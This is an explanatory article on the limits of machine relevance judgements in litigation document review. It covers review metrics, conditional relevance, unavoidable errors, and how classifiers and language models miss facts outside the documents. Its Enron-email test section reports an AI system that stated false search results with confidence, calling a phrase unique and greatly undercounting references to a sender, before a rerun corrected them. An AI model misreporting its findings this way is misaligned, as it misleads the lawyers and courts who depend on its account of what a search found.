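# Limits of machine relevance judgements in litigation: context outside the documents and the case for human review

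## What is document review, and how is its quality measured?

Document review is the part of a lawsuit in which a party goes through its own records and decides which of them it must give to the other side. It is part of discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents and information. In England and Wales this stage is called disclosure, and a party has to hand over less, mainly the documents it relies on and those that help or harm any party's case. Lawyers once did all of this by reading paper. Software now makes many of the decisions. It first used classifiers trained on lawyers' examples, and since about 2023 it has used language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

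Software that decides what a party must hand over may lack some of the facts that bear on the decision, and people may not know them either. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, give the example of an email whose entire text is "sure — let's do it!" The writer may have been agreeing to a crime or to lunch. If the message being answered is in the document set (all the documents that the lawyers have collected and loaded for review), a reader or a program can look it up; this is in-set context. If the proposal was made by telephone, nothing in the set shows what the writer agreed to. That information is outside context, and only someone who was on the call, or who has talked to someone who was, can supply it.

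### One email, from collection to production

Suppose the email is in a sales manager's mailbox, and customers are suing the manager's company for fixing prices with a competitor. The customers' lawyers, who haven't seen the company's records, send written requests, one of which asks for all communications about agreements on price. A document that falls within a request is called responsive, and under the US federal rules the company must produce it even if it matters little to the case. The two sides' lawyers meet to agree on how wide the search will be, and a judge decides if they cannot.

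To collect the documents, the company's lawyers and technical staff then choose whose files to copy and which date ranges and file types to include. The people they choose are called custodians, and the sales manager is an obvious one. If the only copy of the email had been in the mailbox of someone left off the list, no later step would have recovered it. Software next sets aside exact duplicates, which can make up most of a collection. Oard and Webber report that 63% of messages were copies of others in the Enron collection, a standard research test set of emails from the bankrupt energy company. Each email stays with its attachments as a document family, which the company eventually produces or withholds as a unit.

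Before the review starts, subject-matter experts (senior lawyers who know the case) write the review protocol. It gives the background to the dispute and the criteria for each request. It also tells reviewers how to mark documents that look privileged or confidential, and when to refer a difficult document to someone more senior. Reviewers learn what the experts know about the case mainly from the protocol, so they usually won't learn facts that the experts leave out of it.

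A first-level reviewer, usually a junior lawyer or one on a short contract, opens the email and marks it responsive or not. Oard and Webber collect figures of 20 to 25 documents an hour from research exercises and cite an industry average of 50 to 60. At the industry average, the sales manager's email gets about a minute. A more senior lawyer then rereads part of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share at 5% to 15% of each reviewer's documents; three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. Most documents therefore get one reading, and the first reviewer's decision on them is final, as Grossman and Cormack note in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2018).

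If the email is responsive, it still needs a privilege check. Privilege is the right to withhold certain confidential communications, chiefly those between lawyer and client for legal advice. Experienced lawyers often check for it in a separate pass over only the responsive documents. They list what they withhold in a log that the other side receives. The remaining responsive documents go to the other side as the production.

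In a 2012 study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Ahmadia and colleagues, review accounted for about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, compared with 19% for processing the data and 8% for collecting it. At 50 documents an hour, reviewing ten million documents would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred lawyers working for a year. Hardly anyone reads a large set in full, and the field has mostly developed by finding ways to avoid doing so.

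### Three tools for reading less

Keyword search spread in the early 2000s. Lawyers draw up a list of terms, and software keeps only the documents that contain them. Butler, in *When tools aren't enough*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, illustrates the weakness with a search for "ice cream", which misses a document that says "gelato". The sales manager's email contains no useful keyword. Lawyers can also badly misjudge how well such a search is working. In a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, as Ahmadia and colleagues recount it, experienced legal staff who knew the documents well believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they were finding about 20%. Keyword search is still used, mostly as a first cut before a more advanced method.

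Predictive coding followed in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Lawyers label some of the documents, a classifier learns from the labels and scores the rest, and documents above a cut-off score go to review or production. Older versions finish training before the main review begins, while newer ones update the scores with each new reviewer decision. Courts soon accepted the method. Judge Andrew Peck approved it in 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex-discrimination suit with about three million emails to search, and three years later he called it settled law that a producing party may use it.

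Language-model review replaces the labelled examples with instructions that the lawyers write. The model applies them to each document and returns a decision with an explanation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says these instructions closely resemble what a human reviewer would get, so the model in effect receives a review protocol. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that experts try the instructions on a small batch, revise them until the answers look right, and test them on a random sample of about 1,000 documents before running the model on all the documents.

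Language models are already widely used among respondents to industry surveys. Nextpoint (2026), a software vendor, reports that 66.2% of respondents to the trade publication eDiscovery Today's yearly survey were using them for document review in actual projects. In ComplexDiscovery's *From deployment to discipline*, on a survey from the first half of 2026, 69% of 49 respondents said their organisations were deploying such models. Both samples come from inside the industry and probably overstate use among litigators generally. Lawyers can also use a model for some review work without letting it make the decision. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* predicted in January 2026 that many large clients would stay wary of letting models decide until courts had ruled.

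On June 30, 2026, the judge in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, declined to interfere with LinkedIn's use of a language model in document review. According to Mondaq's *Court Declines To Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny*, LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 search strings and then ran Relativity's language-model tool on the rest. The tool made the final decisions on responsiveness, and people checked samples of each kind of decision. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) reads the ruling as a sign that courts will treat language models as another form of technology-assisted review, a category that includes the predictive coding they had already accepted.

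### Recall, precision, F1 and elusion

Four numbers describe how well a review went. As Grossman and Cormack insist, they measure any review, including one done entirely by people, though lawyers tend to associate them with software.

For example, a set of 10,000 documents might contain 1,000 that are responsive. A tool marks 1,200 documents as responsive and is right about 800 of them.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
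|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the tool | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Discarded by the tool | 200 | 8,600 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds: 800 / 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of marked documents that really are responsive: 800 / 1,200, or 66.7%. F1 combines the two in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

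Here that comes to 0.727. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a review cannot get a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other. The measure entered the field in 2008 through the legal track of the Text Retrieval Conference, a US government-sponsored series of search evaluations. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because the tool above classifies 94% of the documents correctly, but a tool that marked no documents as relevant would still classify 90% correctly.

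Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive, in this case 200 / 8,800, or 2.3%. In a real case nobody knows that there are 1,000 responsive documents to find, so lawyers draw a random sample from the discarded pile, the elusion sample, and read it. If they read 440 of the 8,800 and find 10 responsive, they can estimate that about 200 were missed and that recall is roughly 800 / (800 + 200). Inferring 97.7% recall from 2.3% elusion is a mistake that Ahmadia and colleagues describe as common. The two figures have different denominators, and the gap between them can be enormous when responsive documents are rare.

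The estimate is also imprecise when responsive documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000, or 2%, are responsive according to an early sample. The review marks 8,500 documents and discards the rest. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 that are responsive, an elusion of 0.67%. Even this low rate implies some 3,300 missed documents and a recall of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 83%. That range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the figure of 10,000 as exact when it too came from a sample. Finding no responsive documents in the elusion sample would not be conclusive either. If 300 randomly chosen discards contain none, one can be 95% confident that elusion is below about 1%, but 1% of the discarded documents in this example is 4,915, nearly half of the estimated 10,000 responsive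 documents.

### Who cares about which number

Of the four measures, courts focus mainly on recall. The duty in discovery is to make a reasonable search for what the other side asked for, and recall comes closest to measuring whether the search worked. The requesting party also cannot see the discarded documents, so it cannot easily find omissions itself. *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020) describes a recall of 75% to 80% as typically appropriate. Ahmadia and colleagues object to treating any such figure as the point where review can stop, because a patent case that depends on core technical documents may call for a different target from a routine employment dispute.

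A producing party could reach 100% recall by handing over everything, but in the worked example its precision would then be 10%. Each document wrongly marked responsive costs money if somebody has to read it and check it for privilege. If nobody does, the party may give its opponent trade secrets or evidence of unrelated wrongdoing. Keeling and colleagues calculate that even at 95% precision, which they call excellent, a batch of 100,000 marked documents contains 5,000 that lawyers would have to find and remove. Lowering a classifier's cut-off score usually raises recall and reduces precision, so the producing party wants a higher cut-off and the requesting party a lower one. Judges also care about precision to some extent, and Oard and Webber note that a court can punish a party for burying the responsive documents among masses of others.

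A recall figure means little unless the reader knows what it covers, and often it covers only the software's part of the work. If keywords first remove a fifth of the responsive documents, and a tool then finds 80% of those that remain, the party can report 80% recall even though the whole search found only 64%. Grossman and Cormack call it illogical to leave the earlier cuts out of the measurement. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* wanted LinkedIn to skip the keywords and run its tool on all the agreed files, but the judge thought the burden too great. Mondaq's *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* reports that two of the 19 custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes of data.

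A recall figure also depends on who decided which documents were responsive. Those decisions, normally made by a subject-matter expert reading a sample, are the reference standard. Ahmadia and colleagues advise that the expert first decide without seeing the tool's answer, and only afterwards look again at the disagreements. This keeps the tool's answer from swaying the expert's first reading, but it does not help when both lack a relevant fact. Suppose the sales manager's "sure — let's do it!" accepted a price-fixing proposal made by telephone. The tool discards the email, the email turns up in the elusion sample, and the expert, who does not know about the call, agrees that it is not responsive. The tool's decision then counts as correct, so recall, precision, F1 and elusion do not reflect the mistake.

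## Why can a document's relevance depend on facts outside the documents?

The sales manager's email has the same words whether he was accepting a price-fixing proposal or an invitation to lunch, but it helps to prove the customers' claim only if he was accepting the proposal. The US definition of relevance, in Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, allows for this. These rules govern what a court may hear at trial, and under Rule 401 an item is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and that fact matters to the outcome. The committee that drafted the rule explained in a note, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), that relevance is a relation between an item and something that a party may properly prove in the case, not an inherent characteristic of the item. Whether the relation holds depends on principles that people have drawn from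 experience or science and apply to the situation.

The definition can be put in terms of probability. Let F be the fact to be proved, E the item of evidence, and K everything else that the person judging it knows. Then E is relevant to F if

P(F | E, K) ≠ P(F | K)

Suppose someone who has not yet seen the email puts the chance that the manager joined a price-fixing agreement at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If K includes nothing about the telephone call, a manager who joined and one who didn't are about equally likely to have written "sure — let's do it!", so the email hardly changes the odds. If K includes the fact that a competitor telephoned ten minutes earlier to propose a common price, that reply might be twenty times as likely from a manager who joined as from one who didn't. Assuming the call by itself left the odds at 1 to 9, the same email would then raise them to 20 to 9, or a probability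 of 69%.

The threshold for relevance is low, and the committee quoted the line "A brick is not a wall" to explain that one item need not prove a whole case. Even so, reviewers in practice look for a visible connection with the case, and the email's only such connection is the call. Taken literally, "any tendency" might cover the email even without the call, since a manager who joined an agreement must have said yes to something, but a reviewer who worked on that basis would have to mark nearly every vague message in the mailbox as relevant.

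### Relevance that depends on another fact

Lawyers call evidence conditionally relevant when it proves something only if a separate fact is true. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, quotes two examples from the drafters' note of 1972. A spoken warning can prove that someone had notice of a danger, but only if that person heard it. A letter can prove an admission by the person whose name is on it, but only if that person wrote or authorised it. By contrast, the drafters saw no such condition in evidence that a murder suspect bought the same kind of weapon the day before the killing.

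Rule 104(b) covers cases where relevance depends on another fact. The party offering the warning must introduce enough proof for a reasonable jury to find that the person heard it. The judge decides only whether the proof meets that standard, not whether the person heard the warning, and may admit the warning on condition that the proof comes later.

The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) proposes removing the concept of conditional relevance from the federal rules. Comments are due by February 15, 2027, and the change could take effect on December 1, 2028 at the earliest. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which voted unanimously to publish the proposal, calls the concept confusing because every question of relevance involves some condition. It relies on a 1992 article by the legal scholar Ronald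 Allen, who argued that evidence bears on a case only through some intermediate premise. Even the weapon purchase counts against the suspect only if he still had the weapon the next day. The dependence is also mutual, because proof that someone heard a voice is irrelevant unless the voice was giving a warning.

Under the proposed wording, a judge deciding whether an item of evidence is relevant could consider the item itself, other evidence, and common knowledge and experience. The committee imagines a trial about an explosion, in which a lawyer asks a witness whether the defendant stored ammonium nitrate fertilizer. The question is plainly relevant in a farming state, where jurors would probably know that this fertilizer is dangerous, but a judge in a city would probably want evidence of the danger first.

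If Allen is right, every document's relevance depends on facts outside it, and the sales manager's email is an ordinary case. For document review, though, it matters a good deal which facts are missing. Anyone can look up what ammonium nitrate does, and a language model has very likely learned it in training, but what a competitor said in a private call can't be looked up. The committee's argument concerns the standard a judge should apply and does not address this practical difference.

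A party that wants to use an item in court knows it exists and can come back with the missing proof. But in discovery, the requesting party never sees a document that the other side's review has discarded, so it cannot supply the fact that would have made the document relevant.

### What a party may ask for in discovery

Review takes place long before trial, when the test for relevance is broader. Federal Civil Rule 26(b)(1) lets a party obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if a court would not admit it as evidence. EDRM, an industry organisation for electronic discovery, reproduces the rule and the drafters' 2015 note on its page *Rule 26*. Until 2015, a judge could, for good cause, extend discovery to anything relevant to the subject matter of the lawsuit. The drafters had heard that judges rarely used this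 power, and they removed it.

The note repeats some examples of what can be relevant to a claim or defence, including other incidents of the same type and information that could impeach a likely witness (damage the witness's credibility). Recognising either kind requires knowledge from outside the document. An expense claim showing that the sales manager was in Chicago on May 3 seems irrelevant until somebody knows that he will testify that he was at home that day.

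Reviewers compare each document with the written requests and seldom apply Rule 26 directly, so the wording of a request determines how much outside context matters. If the customers ask for every email the manager sent in March, a clerk or a simple filter can decide from the date and the sender. If they ask for all communications about agreements on price, the decision depends on what the email was about, and therefore on the call. The customers' lawyers can't easily avoid this by being more specific, because they have to write their requests without access to the records, as Oard and Webber point out. They therefore don't know that there was a call or how the manager replied to it.

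Fewer documents meet the English test, but applying it may require more outside knowledge. A document can be directly on topic without harming either side's case. To decide whether it harms one, a reviewer has to know what each side will argue and which facts would hurt that side.

### Topical and situational relevance

Researchers who build and test search systems have faced the same difficulty. Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, reviews several decades of attempts in information science to define relevance. He too treats relevance as a relation that always involves somebody's intentions and a context, and he thinks the dictionary definition, "pertaining to the matter at hand", covers most of its meaning.

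The oldest approach Saracevic describes, topical relevance, treats relevance as a match between a query and a text. It suits engineers because they can fix a list of queries and compare how well different systems find the matching texts. Most evaluations of search systems have used this approach, including those at the Text Retrieval Conference, whose legal track brought F1 into document review. Saracevic objects that it takes nothing from the user except the query, leaving out what the user already knows and what they want the information for.

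Situational relevance takes those things into account. The term comes from the library theorist Patrick Wilson, who was trying to improve on a logical definition by William Cooper. For Cooper, a sentence s is relevant to a conclusion r if s belongs to some set of premises M that entails r, or entails its opposite, and that no longer does so once s is taken away:

s is relevant to r if there is a set M containing s such that M entails r, but M without s does not

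The spoken warning fits this well. "The foreman shouted that the tank was leaking" and "the driver heard him" together entail that the driver had notice. The conclusion doesn't follow if either sentence is removed, so the relevance of each depends on the other, which is Allen's point. Cooper's definition, however, requires only that a suitable set of premises exists. Wilson added the person's situation, goals and existing information. He also allowed for evidence that makes a conclusion probable without proving it, as nearly all evidence in a lawsuit does.

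On Wilson's account, the sales manager's email is relevant for a lawyer who knows about the call but not for one who doesn't, even if both are working on the same case from the same request. Topical relevance cannot capture this difference because the email hardly has a topic. Conversely, a newspaper article about price fixing in another industry, forwarded to the manager by a colleague, matches the request for communications about agreements on price but may prove nothing.

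Wilson hoped that librarians might index writings by their possible use to particular people as well as by subject, but according to ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, he saw little prospect of it. Similarly, in discovery, the customers' lawyers want whatever will help them win, but they cannot ask for that, and the company could not search for it if they did. The lawyers have to describe topics, dates and people, and hope that the description covers the useful documents.

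### What kinds of fact go missing?

Sometimes the missing fact is in another document in the set. Legal Reader, an online legal magazine, describes a junior lawyer who reads an email on Monday and thinks it is routine. Two weeks and several thousand documents later, a spreadsheet or a contract changes what the email means. The lawyer was missing in-set context, which a better search or a second reading could have supplied. The same sort of fact can be in-set or outside context, depending on whether someone wrote it down and the lawyers collected that document.

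Spoken exchanges are the clearest example of facts outside the documents. Oard and Webber note that in the days of paper most communication left no record, whereas much of it now passes through systems that store it. A proposal once made by telephone may now be made by chat message, and the document set will include it if the lawyers collected the chats. A call that nobody recorded or took notes on leaves at most a log entry showing who spoke to whom and for how long.

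The relevance of many documents also depends on who people were. "Lunch with Karen on Thursday" may be relevant if Karen runs sales at a competitor, but a staff directory in the set will identify only the company's own employees, not Karen. People's roles can also decide whether a message is privileged. What people knew is harder to establish than who they were. An unopened safety report in an engineer's inbox shows that the company had the information, but not whether the engineer knew about it.

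Private and coded words hide a document's topic from anyone who doesn't know the code. Enron's electricity traders gave their schemes in the California market names such as "Death Star", "Fat Boy" and "Get Shorty". In December 2000 lawyers wrote a memo explaining several of these names, so a reviewer who has the memo can find their meaning in the documents. But two competitors who call their price meetings "the golf weekend" will probably not write such a memo. If nobody else knew the code, only they can explain it, and they have good reason not to.

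Business custom can change the meaning of plain words. Suppose a sales manager writes to a colleague, "Leave Hendricks alone, he's theirs." If manufacturers in that trade grant dealers exclusive territories, this may be a reminder to respect a contract. Otherwise, it looks like an agreement to share out customers. People in the industry know which it is and don't need to explain it in an email. This kind of outside context is often the easiest to obtain, because many people know it and most of them have no stake in the case.

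Some of the facts don't exist yet when the reviewer decides. A maintenance note about a sticking valve is routine until the valve fails. An account of a meeting may matter only after a witness has described the meeting differently. The legal theory can change too. The drafters of Rule 26 noted in 2015 that what a party learns in discovery may support a new claim, which then alters the scope of discovery. If the customers first allege price fixing and later add a claim that the competitors divided customers among themselves, the email about Hendricks becomes far more important. A reviewer who discarded it before the amendment may have been right at the time. The customers' lawyers may already be planning such a claim, but the company's reviewers have no way of knowing.

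Finally, the records may have gaps. Two managers may settle a deal over dinner and write nothing down, or one of them may confirm it from a personal phone that the lawyers never collected. The reviewer can't tell these cases apart. The company's lawyers can go back for the phone and add its records to the documents under review, but for the dinner they can only ask the people who were there.

### How many errors are unavoidable?

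Missing facts limit how accurate any decision can be. Suppose 1,000 emails in a set have the same text, "Done, as discussed", and 300 of them concern the disputed deal. A rule based only on the text has no basis for separating those 300 from the rest. Discarding all the emails misses 300 relevant ones, while marking them all relevant is wrong for 700. Choosing at random doesn't help, since marking a share q of them relevant produces 300 + 400q errors on average, which is lowest when q is zero.

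The general version works in the same way. Let x be everything the rule can see about a document. If it marks the document relevant, it will be wrong with probability P(not relevant | x). If it doesn't, it will be wrong with probability P(relevant | x). The best it can do is to pick the smaller of the two each time. Averaged over all the documents, its error rate is therefore at least

E[min(P(relevant | x), P(not relevant | x))]

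Statisticians call this the Bayes error. In the set below, the 1,000 emails are part of a larger collection of 5,000.

| Text of the email | Emails | Relevant | Best decision | Unavoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Done, as discussed" | 1,000 | 300 | Discard | 300 |
| "Revised price agreement attached" | 200 | 190 | Mark relevant | 10 |
| "Canteen closed on Friday" | 3,800 | 0 | Discard | 0 |
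| Total | 5,000 | 490 | | 310 |

The lowest possible error rate here is 310 / 5,000, or 6.2%, and nearly all of it comes from one ambiguous message. Real emails are seldom identical word for word. For a text that occurs only once, the probability of relevance means how often such a text would be relevant across the situations that could have produced it. Better software can bring the error rate closer to the limit, but getting below it requires information beyond the text.

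More information can lower the minimum number of errors a rule makes, and never raises it. Suppose the sales manager sent 400 of the 1,000 ambiguous emails, of which 280 concern the deal, and other people sent 600, of which 20 do. A rule that also sees the sender can mark the manager's emails as relevant and discard the rest. It then makes 120 errors on the manager's emails and 20 on the others, for a total of 140, compared with 300 if it discarded all 1,000. The sender's name is already in the set, so using it takes almost no extra work. How much software can gain from threads, attachments and written background on the case depends on the system. The remaining errors depend on what was said before each email was sent, which is outside context if nobody recorded it.

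A person who has only the text faces the same limit. A contract reviewer who reads "Done, as discussed" with the review protocol beside her has no more information about the email than a language model with the same protocol, and she too will get at least 300 of the 1,000 emails wrong if she treats them alike. Experience may help her judge which reading is more likely, but she still can't tell which emails are the exceptions. If a colleague who sat in on the negotiations can correctly pick out 250 of the 300 exceptions, and marks none of the others by mistake, the errors fall from 300 to 50. He can do this because he was there, so a human reviewer who wasn't would not have the same advantage.

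The limit weights both kinds of error equally, which courts and parties usually don't. If missing a relevant email is c times as bad as handing over an irrelevant one, it is better to mark a document relevant whenever c × P(relevant | x) is greater than P(not relevant | x). For the ambiguous emails, this means whenever c exceeds 7/3. In the 5,000-email set, the rule with the fewest errors has a recall of only 39%, at 95% precision. Also marking every "Done, as discussed" email relevant raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 41%. A party can therefore avoid withholding relevant documents despite the missing context, if it is willing to hand over several hundred irrelevant ones or pay someone to check them.

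The law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one, so a company may have met its duty if its reviewers judged each email sensibly on what they could see. In that sense, missing the 300 emails about the deal may not be an error, but the customers still don't have them.

The limit is hard to measure in an actual lawsuit. Calculating it requires knowing the true relevance of every document, and an expert cannot provide this without the unrecorded facts that some of those judgements depend on. A tool's error rate can even be lower than the true limit when it is measured against such an expert's decisions.

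### A test on the Enron emails

The examples so far are mostly invented, but similar gaps occur in real document sets. *AI-Assisted Evidence and the Dossier Space Experiment* (Tombs, 2026) proposed a trial of ordinary AI systems on evidential work, under rules meant to keep their reasoning open to challenge. Ken Tombs, who has experience as an expert witness, then ran the trial over the summer on the Enron emails, a collection of 517,402 files. He used off-the-shelf AI and a standard Windows workstation, and processing cost about £500. A human operator approved each question, one AI system searched and analysed the files, and another checked its work.

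For one task, Tombs chose an email about six failed trades that Torrey Moorer sent to Daren Farmer in May 2000. It begins by mentioning a telephone conversation with Farmer and a fax. Tombs wanted to know whether any other record of the call, the fax or the trades existed. The AI searched both directly, with the computer's ordinary search tools, and through a server designed to log every search. The direct search took about 15 minutes and produced 27 candidate messages, but found nothing to corroborate the call. The search through the server took about 26 minutes and produced 34 candidates. Tombs could not fully explain the difference because he had not kept the raw results of the direct search.

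A later rerun reached the same main conclusion, that Farmer's mailbox for the period has no independent record of the call or the fax. It also corrected two confident statements the AI had made earlier in the work. The AI had described a phrase as unique in the collection, but it appears in 38 files. The AI had also put the number of references to Moorer at 16, when there are 2,325.

The test shows how a real business email can depend on a conversation that its recipient's mailbox doesn't otherwise record. It doesn't establish that the contents of the call are outside context, because its conclusion covers only one mailbox, and a note of the call or a copy of the fax might be elsewhere in the collection. A search that undercounts references to the sender by a factor of about 145 is a poor basis for ruling that out. Before lawyers decide that a fact is nowhere in the set, they need to know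 how thorough the search was, or they could end up interviewing witnesses about something already in their files.

The email is also easier to judge than the sales manager's in one respect, because it refers openly to a call, a fax and some trades. A reviewer could mark it responsive to a request for documents about the failed trades without knowing what Moorer and Farmer had said to each other. If the request concerned something they had discussed only on the telephone, the reviewer could at least tell from the opening words that information was missing, which is much harder to tell from "Sure — let's do it!"

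Tombs also looked into John Dudmesh, whom a spreadsheet from Enron's personnel department lists as a contractor. Tombs introduces him with an imagined courtroom scene, in which a defence lawyer argues that "contractor" could mean many things at Enron. Some contractors installed technical systems, while some arrangements described in similar terms later led to criminal proceedings, and the documents don't show which kind Dudmesh was. The spreadsheet and Dudmesh are real, and he is Tombs's neighbour. With AI, it took about fifteen minutes to work out what the documents showed about him and to draft questions for him. Dudmesh agreed to take part, so Tombs could compare the documents with his account of working at Enron as it collapsed. In a lawsuit, that account would also need checking, because he would be describing a job from about 25 years earlier and would have an interest in how it looked.

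## What does each kind of software see, and can the missing context be supplied?

Predictive coding and language-model review both normally judge a document by its own text. Outside knowledge reaches a predictive coding classifier only through the labels that lawyers put on documents. Somebody can also write that knowledge into a language model's instructions.

### How a classifier scores a document

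For a classifier, a document is a list of numbers, one for each word. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, set out one way to calculate them. Their software drops very common words, using a standard list, and any word that occurs only once in the collection. It cuts the others down to their stems, so that "prices" and "pricing" count as the same word, and gives each one a value:

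value = (1 + ln tf) × ln(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the set, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. In a set of 100,000 documents, one mention of "price" has a value of about 3.0 if 5,000 documents contain the word. One mention of "Hendricks", which only 50 documents contain, has a value of 7.6. The software then scales the values so that long documents don't count for more than short ones. It ignores word order.

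In Cormack and Grossman's set-up, the sales manager's email "sure — let's do it!" would reach the classifier as an empty document, because all four of its words are on the list of common words they removed.

A linear model turns the values into a score. Logistic regression, a common choice, works like this:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is the value of a word in the document, each w is the coefficient the model learned for that word, and b is a constant. Suppose the four words of "Revised price agreement attached" each have a scaled value of 0.5. If b is −3 and the coefficients are 1, 4, 3 and 0, then z is −3 + 0.5 × 8 = 1, and the score is 0.73. With a cut-off of 0.5, the email goes on to review or production.

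The coefficients come from documents that lawyers have labelled. A simple training method goes through these documents many times and adjusts each coefficient a little:

change in w = r × (y − score) × x

The step size r is a small number, and y is 1 if the lawyer marked the document responsive and 0 if not. The formula includes the lawyer's judgement only as y, without her reasons. Because x is zero for words not in the document, her label changes coefficients only for words it contains. Labelling an empty document changes only b, which moves every score in the set in the same direction.

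In continuous active learning, lawyers and software take turns. Cormack and Grossman's version starts with one relevant document, either a real one or a text made from the wording of the request. The software adds 100 random documents, provisionally treats them as irrelevant and trains the model. A lawyer then reviews the highest-scoring document. The software drops the random documents, keeps the lawyer's decision as a training example and repeats the cycle with a slightly larger batch. Lawyers stop when relevant documents become scarce. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, describes using the method in an Irish lawsuit over the failure of an insurance company. Their barristers stopped once fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three successive batches of 200.

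Each barrister had a briefing pack with a description of the request, the wording behind it and examples of relevant documents. The classifier received some sample documents and then the barristers' yes-or-no decisions.

### What a label can carry

Suppose a lawyer learns from an interview that "the golf weekend" means a price meeting, and she marks a dozen emails about it as responsive. The coefficient for "golf" rises, and so do the scores of other emails that mention golf. Her knowledge affects the scores of these other emails because it happened to correlate with a word they contain, but some of them will be about actual golf.

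A reviewer's knowledge carries over much less well for the 1,000 emails that read "Done, as discussed", of which 300 concern the disputed deal. If a colleague who sat in on the negotiations labelled every one correctly, the classifier would have 300 yeses and 700 noes for the same text. It would give all of them, and the next such email, a score of roughly 0.3. His labels would be right for the emails he had read, but the model could not extend them to any others.

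In continuous active learning, lawyers read the highest-scoring documents first and stop when relevant ones become rare, so they may never open an email whose words resemble nothing they have marked as relevant. Someone who knows about the telephone call would then have no chance to label the sales manager's reply.

Vendors may advise reviewers to keep outside knowledge out of their labels. Relativity's *Best practices for Active Learning review* tells them to follow the "four corners" rule, which means judging a document only by the text in its body. If a reviewer marks an email responsive because of its attachment, date or mailbox, the classifier learns to look for words that have nothing to do with the case. Relativity says one or two such labels do no harm, but if there are many, it suggests recording them in a separate field that the classifier doesn't use.

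The same classifier ignores numbers and filters out email headers and signatures. In the earlier example, adding the sender's name cut the unavoidable errors on the ambiguous emails from 300 to 140. This classifier would not achieve that reduction, even though the name is in the file, so the lawyers would have to sort the emails by sender themselves.

### How a language model reviews a document

*Beyond the Bar* (Omrani, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that Relativity and the consultancy Redgrave Data tested in a live lawsuit. Senior lawyers wrote a review protocol as they would for human reviewers. The developers copied parts of it into a prompt, including the definition of responsiveness, the important people and terms, and the issues in the case. They left out the sections on privilege and personal data because irrelevant instructions were likely to make the model's answers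 worse.

The software combined this prompt with one document, sent both to the model (GPT-4, and later GPT-4 Turbo), saved the answer and went on to the next document with the same prompt. The prompt told the model to begin by quoting passages that might make the document responsive. It then had to give reasons for and against and, last of all, a score. A score of −1 meant an undefined error. The others ran from 0 to 4:

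| Score | Meaning | Counted in the test as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough information to score | Not responsive |
| 1 | Not responsive | Not responsive |
| 2 | Borderline | Responsive |
| 3 | Responsive | Responsive |
| 4 | Very responsive | Responsive |

The zero matters for documents like the sales manager's email, which doesn't show what he had agreed to. A model that correctly identified this gap would have given the email a 0, and the test would have counted it as not responsive, along with the canteen notices. A law firm could instead send documents that score 0 to somebody who knows the case.

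Omrani and colleagues state that their method assumes each document's content is enough to decide whether it is responsive, without other documents or other information. They add that predictive coding usually makes the same assumption, and that issues outside the "four corners" of the document need a separate workflow, which they don't describe.

In their test, the model also had less background than the people. The prompt contained only the initial protocol, whereas the first-level reviewers learned about the case as they worked, and the senior lawyers who set the reference standard drew on everything they knew. Omrani and colleagues don't report how many of the model's errors came from this gap. The model still found an estimated 96% of the responsive documents, so identifying most of them apparently didn't require the extra knowledge.

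Relativity's commercial tool, aiR for Review (now aiR Review), works in much the same way. According to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, it reviews each document independently and doesn't learn from earlier ones. Relativity's *Revising the prompt criteria* (January 2026) warns that the tool can't match a human decision that relied on an attachment or anything else beyond the document's extracted text. A stronger model would read each document better, but it would still receive only one at a time.

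Unlike a classifier, a language model also has general knowledge from its training. This includes what a cartel is and how executives tend to write about one, but not who Karen is.

### Adding context from the document set

The easiest context to add is the rest of the document family. A responsive attachment already brings its email into the production, however little the email says. The difficult families are those in which no document looks responsive on its own. For example, an email might read "These are the numbers he and I settled on" without mentioning price, and its attachment might be an untitled list of figures with no reference to an agreement. A reader who has both can see the connection, and putting the whole family into one prompt would give a model the chance to see it too.

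Threads help in a similar way. A reply usually includes the earlier messages below it, so a tool that reads the last email in a thread can often read the whole conversation. If the competitor's proposal had come by email and the manager had forwarded it to his boss, who answered "sure — let's do it!", the thread would show what the boss had agreed to. Length is the main constraint. Relativity accepts documents with between 0.05 kilobytes (about 50 characters) and 300 kilobytes of text, and many of those above 150 kilobytes produce errors. The sales manager's reply has about 20 characters, so the tool wouldn't accept a file that contained only his words.

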